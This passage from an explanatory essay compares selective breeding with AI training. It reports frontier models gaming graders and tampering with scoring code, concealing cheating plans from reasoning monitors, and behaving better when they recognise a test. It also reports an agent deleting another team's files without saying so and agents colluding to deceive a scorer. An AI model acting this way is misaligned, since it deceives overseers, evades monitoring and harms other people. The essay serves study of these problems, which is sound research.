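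| Ofria's organisms | Slow copying in a test | Slow copying everywhere | Organisms that stopped copying during the test | Gaming |
| GenProg's repairs | Tests passed | Working programs | Empty output, deleted answer files | Gaming |
| Layzell's oscillator | Strong output at a steady frequency | An oscillator | A radio receiver | Gaming |
| Thompson's circuit | Telling two tones apart on one chip | A circuit that works anywhere* | Errors outside the temperatures it evolved in | Mismatch |

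None of the six cases involving farm animals and pets is clearly gaming. The only clear case from agriculture is barnyard grass, which nobody bred on purpose. Two of the seven cases with laboratory animals are gaming, as are two of the three with molecules and four of the five with programs and circuits.

These proportions are weak evidence of how often gaming happens. Lehman and colleagues chose the software stories because they were surprising, and writers on AI chose hens and pugs because something had gone wrong with them. But the difference between farms and computers is probably real. A dairy farmer sells the milk that the criterion counts, so a cow can hardly raise her score without producing something the farmer wants. Layzell's very short measurements, by contrast, could not distinguish an oscillator from a radio. A hen also cannot edit her egg record, whereas GenProg's programs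 could delete the file containing the correct answers. An AI agent working on a computer can also often access the code that scores it.

### Cheating by current AI systems

In June 2025, METR, a non-profit that tests the most capable AI models, described many cases of gaming in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*. Models from several developers got impossibly high scores by exploiting bugs in the scoring code or interfering with the set-up of the task. When METR asked the models about such strategies, they disavowed them. Unlike the robot arm that flipped a Lego block, these models could say what the user wanted. Their answers don't establish what drives them during a task, but they make misunderstanding an unlikely explanation for the gaming.

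In a later test, METR detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had run with the same software. One of the model's methods was to put code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the task's hidden tests (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*).

*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports cheating in all of the institute's tests of what models can do. In its cybersecurity tests, models have to find hidden strings of text in a simulated computer system while obeying explicit rules. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that five models from OpenAI and Anthropic all tried to get around the rules. GPT-5.4's cheating rate was 14.1%. AISI points out that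 cheating can make a model seem to have an ability it lacks. The NADPH screen similarly made a wasteful enzyme look productive.

The widest public comparison is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. For each of 20 models, it gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rates ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios cover 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeated each variant five times. The margins of error are wide enough that another round of tests could easily change the order of the best few models. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, cheated in 4.1% of runs, with an interval of 1.2% to 7.8%.

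More capable models do not always cheat more often. Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs and its successor in 4.1%. Google's Gemini 4 models cheated in between 8.0% and 19.5% of runs, far less often than Gemini 3.8 Flash. Krakovna and colleagues had warned that a better algorithm can find intricate ways to score that a poorer one would miss. Developers can reduce how often a model cheats even if it has become more able to do so.

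Gray Swan also uses a broader definition than the one applied to the breeding cases. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of program files. It deleted 9,100 MB of files that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion. Since the agent freed up the space, the harm to the other team is closer to a side effect, like lameness in a chicken that reached its target weight.

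The rates also depend heavily on the scenarios. Gray Swan gives Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 the same rate, 4.1%. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports averages of about 10% for Fable 5.2 and 30% for Opus 5.5 on an unfinished benchmark. Some Fable 5.2 runs that looked honest included false statements about which numbers its code used.

In one environment built to tempt models to cheat, peralice added a sentence at the top of the prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating fell from 34% of runs to 7%, while the earlier Fable 5.1's hardly changed, falling from 57% to 53%. The experiment took only a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. If the result holds, a model may score low on cheating partly because it recognizes the test, as Ofria's organisms did.

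### Training one behaviour and changing others

In November 2025 MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that a model that learned to cheat at programming tasks also misbehaved in situations unlike its training. They had given the model documents describing ways to cheat, then trained it on tasks where those cheats earned reward. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) cites the study for one example of this misbehaviour, sabotage of research. According to Faisal, Anthropic published further evidence in August 2026 that cheating in training carries over into more serious misbehaviour.

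A breeder would call the sabotage a correlated response, because training rewarded cheating, not sabotage. The same parameters affect many of a network's behaviours, as one gene affects many traits, so a change that makes cheating more likely can alter other behaviours. Højmark and colleagues attribute the spread more specifically to the model learning to pursue the grader's approval as a goal separate from doing the task.

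When learning to cheat makes a language model misbehave in other ways, developers can reduce the effect with inoculation prompting, which has no equivalent in breeding. They tell the model during training that the shortcut is acceptable. The model can still learn the shortcut, but less of the other misbehaviour comes with it, presumably because it is no longer learning to defy instructions. The correlation between cheating and sabotage therefore depends partly on what developers said about cheating, whereas a breeder's view of aggression has no effect on how it correlates with laying in hens. Inoculation prompting is only a partial fix and can still change the model in unwanted ways.

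Correlated responses can also be beneficial. OpenAI trained models in realistic scenarios, rewarding traits such as truthfulness and willingness to accept correction, and several other measures of good behaviour also improved. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, repeated the main results on a small open model, GPT-OSS-20B. The gains extended to subjects outside the training data, and the model became harder to corrupt by telling it to play a bad character. The effect was much weaker on other models. They suggest that their training data weren't good enough for those models, or that newer models had less room to improve. The second limit also applies to breeding, where selection stops working when nearly every animal already has the trait.

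### Penalizing what a monitor can see

In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker and colleagues at OpenAI had a second AI model read the text in which a model reasons before it acts. During training, they penalized any plan to cheat that appeared there. The model often kept taking shortcuts, but its plans no longer appeared in the text.

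Penalizing a model for shortcuts it describes in its reasoning closely resembles the weeding that made barnyard grass look like rice. Farmers removed the grass they could recognize, and the penalty discouraged the shortcuts that the model described. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of described shortcuts and 10% of the others. An undescribed shortcut is then nine times as likely to keep its reward, so training will make such shortcuts more common even if nobody intended to reward concealment. Baker and colleagues advise developers against putting strong training pressure on what a model writes in its reasoning. If developers read the reasoning without rewarding or penalizing it, training is less likely to make it misleading.

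Hu and colleagues describe the same problem for automated monitors generally. A monitor that catches cheating early in training may later miss it, because the penalized model has learned to cheat too subtly for the monitor to detect, to imitate the monitor's verdict, or to bypass the monitor altogether.

Hu and colleagues propose a method called GRAFT. When a monitor detects cheating, training confines what the model learns from that attempt to a designated set of parameters, rather than penalizing the attempt. The developers remove those parameters after training. Removing them also prevented kinds of cheating that the monitor could not detect, while the model still learned the task. The closest equivalent in breeding would be to move all of a line's genes for pecking onto one chromosome and then delete it. Poultry breeders cannot do this. So far, Hu and colleagues have demonstrated the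 method only with small models and simple monitors.

### Choosing among variants and adjusting parameters

A breeder can select only among the variants that mutation and the shuffling of genes have already produced, and only once a generation. Gradient descent instead calculates how a small change in each parameter would affect the error, then adjusts all the parameters at once in the direction that reduces the error.

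Ordinary pretraining, in which a language model learns to predict text, has little in common with breeding because the parameter changes are calculated directly from the error. Reinforcement learning is closer to breeding. In a widely used method called GRPO, the model makes several partly random attempts at the same task, and a grader scores each one. The training program compares each score with the group's average. It then uses gradient descent to work out which parameters made the good attempts likely, and adjusts the parameters to make better attempts more likely and worse ones less likely. The variants arise by chance, as they do on a farm, and the grader resembles a breeder because it only scores finished attempts.

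Machine learning experiments also involve far more attempts than breeding experiments have animals. Even the small experiment by Samyani and Jozdien made 100 updates, each based on 16 attempts at each of 32 tasks, or 51,200 attempts in all. A behaviour that turned up once in 10,000 attempts would have appeared about five times, whereas Muir could not have expected to see a trait that rare in his hens.

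Luck is a problem in both selective breeding and model training. Some hens lay well because of their place in the barn, and some of a model's attempts score well because a weak test missed an error. A hen passes on only part of her advantage, but a training update strengthens the computation that produced a high score even when the score was lucky. To reduce the effect of luck, breeders keep records on many sisters and developers average over many attempts.

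It is also less clear what is spreading in machine learning. A breeder can point to a hen, and a geneticist to a gene, but training produces a single network. Betley (2026), in *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, quotes one proposal that the units are "cognitive patterns", computations inside the model that affect what it does and gain or lose influence as training rewards or penalizes the results. In *Slouching Towards Interpretability*, CarolusRenniusVitellius (2026) describes once thinking that researchers could treat circuits, small groups of connected parts in a network, as competing units and work out their boundaries later, but now argues that drawing those boundaries is the main difficulty, since different definitions of a circuit lead to very different predictions. Without agreed units, a claim that training "selected for" deception is hard to test, although researchers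 can still count how often a model deceives.

### A model that can reason about its grader

Unlike a hen, a language model can know a great deal about its training, including that an automated grader scores its answers. Højmark and colleagues call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it bases its behaviour on what it believes the grader rewards. When the grader rewards what the developers want, such a model behaves just like one that aims to do what they want, so the developers cannot tell the two apart by behaviour alone.

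Researchers tested whether a model was reward-seeking by changing its beliefs about what the grader preferred. They fine-tuned one copy of the model on thousands of invented documents stating that the grader preferred one thing and the users or developers the opposite. They fine-tuned a second copy on documents in which these preferences were reversed. If each copy's behaviour follows the preference its documents gave the grader, the model is reward-seeking.

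Most of the tests used harmless programming habits, such as using single or double quotation marks. The researchers first tried changing the models' beliefs about what only one party wanted, but the models' beliefs about everyone else tended to change in the same way. They also tested the method on models that were each trained to please the grader, the users or the developers, and it identified the right party each time on short Python programming tasks.

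The main experiment studied OpenAI's o3 during a training run that was meant to improve its capabilities and included no safety training. In one task, the model had promised a supervisor that it would be honest, but it could complete the work only by breaking that promise.

| Version of o3 | Broken promises if the grader rewards completion | Broken promises if the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
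|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The later version kept its promise more often than the earlier one when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, so it was not simply less honest. Training had made its honesty depend much more on its beliefs about the grader. In about 30% of transcripts from the researchers' tests for reward-seeking, the o3 versions also wrote explicitly about what the grader would reward.

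Training a model to cheat had a similar effect. The open model gpt-oss-120b shifted towards the grader's supposed preference by 33 percentage points on average, and a version trained to cheat shifted by 86. This may help explain Anthropic's results, because a model that learns to satisfy the grader can apply what it learned to many tasks.

The effect did not appear when vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, made the same comparison on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. Olmo 3's training may have been too short or too narrow to produce the effect, or the model may not have been capable enough to reason usefully about graders.

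A model can also game a test of reward-seeking. Some models identified the conflict between grader and user as a test and chose the user because they predicted that the evaluators would approve. Højmark and colleagues put the beliefs into training documents partly because a capable model may treat a preference stated in the prompt as a test. Tryon's rats could not suspect that they were being tested, although their fear of the machinery could spoil a test of learning.

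### The mathematics of selection applied to training

The breeder's equation is a special case of a more general formula published by George Price in 1970:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄

Here z is the trait, z̄ is its average, and w is the number of offspring an individual leaves. The covariance measures whether individuals with more of the trait leave more offspring than average. The last term covers any difference between parents and their offspring, which could come from mutation or a change in living conditions.

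The formula does not require genes, so each attempt by a model can count as an individual, with z equal to 1 if the attempt shows some behaviour and 0 if it does not. If a share π of attempts shows the behaviour, the covariance is π(1 − π) times the difference in average w between attempts with and without it. The covariance is zero when no attempt or every attempt shows the behaviour, so the behaviour cannot spread.

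The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) derives a formula of this kind for GRPO. Suppose attempts with the behaviour score g higher than the others, in units of the normal spread of scores. Relative to the group average, they then score (1 − π)g above it and the others πg below it. Each update strengthens or weakens a behaviour in proportion to both its relative score and how common it is. The log-odds of the behaviour, L = ln[π/(1 − π)], therefore changes with each batch of attempts by

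ΔL ≈ 2κηg · π(1 − π)

where κη is a constant that depends on how the developers run the training.

The report estimated κη from a single run and used it to predict how far different parts of the reward would rise. The starting model gave some indication of how it would later behave, but predictions improved when they combined how common a behaviour was at the start with its advantage under the reward. The formula also accurately predicted how well changes to the reward would suppress misbehaviour.

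They find that the average reward changes at a rate of κησ_R, where σ_R is the standard deviation of scores within a group of attempts. The breeder's equation has the same form. Because the selection differential S equals iσ_P, the equation can be written R = ih²σ_P, and κη takes the place of selection intensity (i) times heritability (h²). In both formulas, progress slows as the standard deviation shrinks. Training also cannot reward an answer the model never produces, so in *Beam Model Technical Report* the reward levels off at about the share of tasks that the model can solve at least once in several attempts.

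Under GRPO, a rare behaviour spreads differently from a rare trait in breeding. The odds that a weed was rice-like grew by the same factor every season, however rare such weeds were. In the GRPO formula, if g stays the same, the log-odds of a behaviour change 25 times as fast when half of the attempts show it as when 1% do. A behaviour that starts at 10% of attempts therefore reaches half in about an eighth of the time needed by one that starts at 1%. For the weeds, the same head start would only halve the time. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* calls this kind of growth "rich-get-richer". If this pattern holds in large training runs, developers have good reason to look for cheating before reinforcement learning starts, when it may still be rare enough to spread slowly.

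None of these formulas predicts which other behaviours will change, but the mathematics of correlated responses carries over surprisingly well. Let two behaviours x and y each have a gradient, the list of parameter changes that would increase it fastest. One small step along x's gradient changes y by

Δy = Δx · c · |∇y|/|∇x|

where |∇x| and |∇y| are the lengths of the gradients and c is the cosine of the angle between them. In breeding, the correlated response in y divided by the response in x is r_A · σ_Ay/σ_Ax, where σ_Ax and σ_Ay are the genetic standard deviations of the two traits. So c corresponds to the genetic correlation, and the lengths of the gradients to the amounts of genetic variation. If the gradients have equal length and c is 0.2, y rises by a fifth as much as x.

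A developer can calculate c from a single network, while a breeder needs records on thousands of relatives to estimate r_A. But the value of c applies only to one small step and can change over a long training run, just as heritability changes over many generations of selection. The developer also has to know which behaviour y to examine. Chicken breeders did not know which trait to examine when wooden breast appeared.

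The most ambitious attempt at a general theory so far is *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. Their framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, is meant to measure which training pressures make a trait more common, and they report testing it on several ways of training models. They predict that, for the same amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks, including reward-seeking.

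A simple calculation shows why. Suppose training uses 100 kinds of task, and each has its own trick that the model uses in 10% of attempts. Updates from one kind of task strengthen only that task's trick, but updates from all 100 strengthen the general habit of working out what the grader rewards. If both strategies raise the score equally, the general habit grows faster from the start as long as it appears in more than 0.1% of attempts. With 1,000 kinds of task, the threshold falls to 0.01%. Plotted against the number of kinds of task on logarithmic scales, the threshold is a straight line, and *Physics of RL* finds a boundary of roughly that shape in a toy model of the same question.

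Egg companies test hen families on several farms because a hen that does well everywhere is less likely to fail with a customer. Varied training should likewise reduce mismatches between test and use, but a reward-seeking model also does well on every task that has a grader. Adding tasks may therefore replace many narrow tricks with a general habit of seeking reward, which would be harder to notice because its results are usually good.

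Developers also select between whole models when they keep some versions or training recipes and drop others. Breeders' terms apply almost literally to this kind of selection. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) treats recipes as a breeding population with a heritable trait and uses the selection differential, which is the difference between the average of the selected parents and the average of all recipes. The paper warns that selection can fail if the top-scoring recipes have improved a proxy but do worse in actual use.

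*Alignment by Socialization* (2026) uses a different model, in which people keep or discard copies of an agent according to what each copy did. All copies face the same situation in a given generation. Suppose people reward one action in 90% of generations and the alternative in the rest, and only rewarded copies leave successors, each the same number. A family of agents that always took the more popular action would die out the first time people rewarded the other. In the long run, the fastest-growing family takes the popular action 90% of the time, so selection would favour inconsistency even if people wanted the same action nearly every time. Updates that average over many different tasks avoid this problem because they don't depend on a single situation.

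These formulas also mostly describe averages. Rudd-Jones, Pérez-Ortiz and Musolesi note that the equations commonly used to analyse several learning agents leave out random effects and therefore give only the overall trend. The breeder's equation similarly leaves out genetic drift, so Belyaev could not have used it to predict whether white patches would spread by chance in one small population of foxes.

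### Scoring AI agents as a group

Muir's cage experiment suggests training AI agents that work together by rewarding the team instead of each member. Suppose four agents share a fixed amount of computing time, and an agent that takes extra gains 5 points while each of the others loses 2. Training on individual scores rewards taking extra because of the 5-point gain. Once all four agents have learned to do it, each gains 5 points and loses 6. Rewarding the team's total score would discourage taking extra from the beginning, because the total falls by 1 point for each agent that does it.

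Individual scoring can train the four agents to exploit one another even if they are copies of the same model. In Griffing's theory, an individual's own score fully reflects its effect on the group when the members are clones. But reinforcement learning selects among the agents' attempts, which differ because each agent makes separate random choices. In those choices, two copies of a model are as unrelated as two quail from different families.

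Team scoring has the same drawback as group selection among unrelated animals that do not affect each other, where the response is inversely proportional to the square root of the group's size. One agent's good attempt barely changes a large team's average, and with 256 agents the signal would be a sixteenth as strong. Researchers in multi-agent learning often use a compromise called a difference reward, which estimates how much worse the team would have done without a given agent's contribution. It has the same purpose as Muir's index for quail.

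Rewarding the team does not narrow the gap between the team's score and what people want. Hens in a shared cage could raise the egg count only by laying more eggs or letting each other live. AI agents can also raise a team's score by cooperating to cheat. According to Faisal, in July 2026 about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to stay isolated during a cybersecurity benchmark exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board, looking for ways to deceive the automatic scorer. If that cooperation had worked, a team reward would have favoured it.

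Cheating can also spread through a team without any training. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. When agents learned that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they could see anyone else's work. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat they saw, 34% still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

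Copying of this kind would make the members of a team more alike and the teams more different from each other. In breeding, such differences make group selection stronger, as when Muir housed sisters together. With AI agents, if the grader reliably caught cheating and penalized the whole team, team scoring could remove the cheating quickly. If the grader missed it, teams in which everyone had copied the cheating would score best, and team scoring would spread it faster than individual scoring would.
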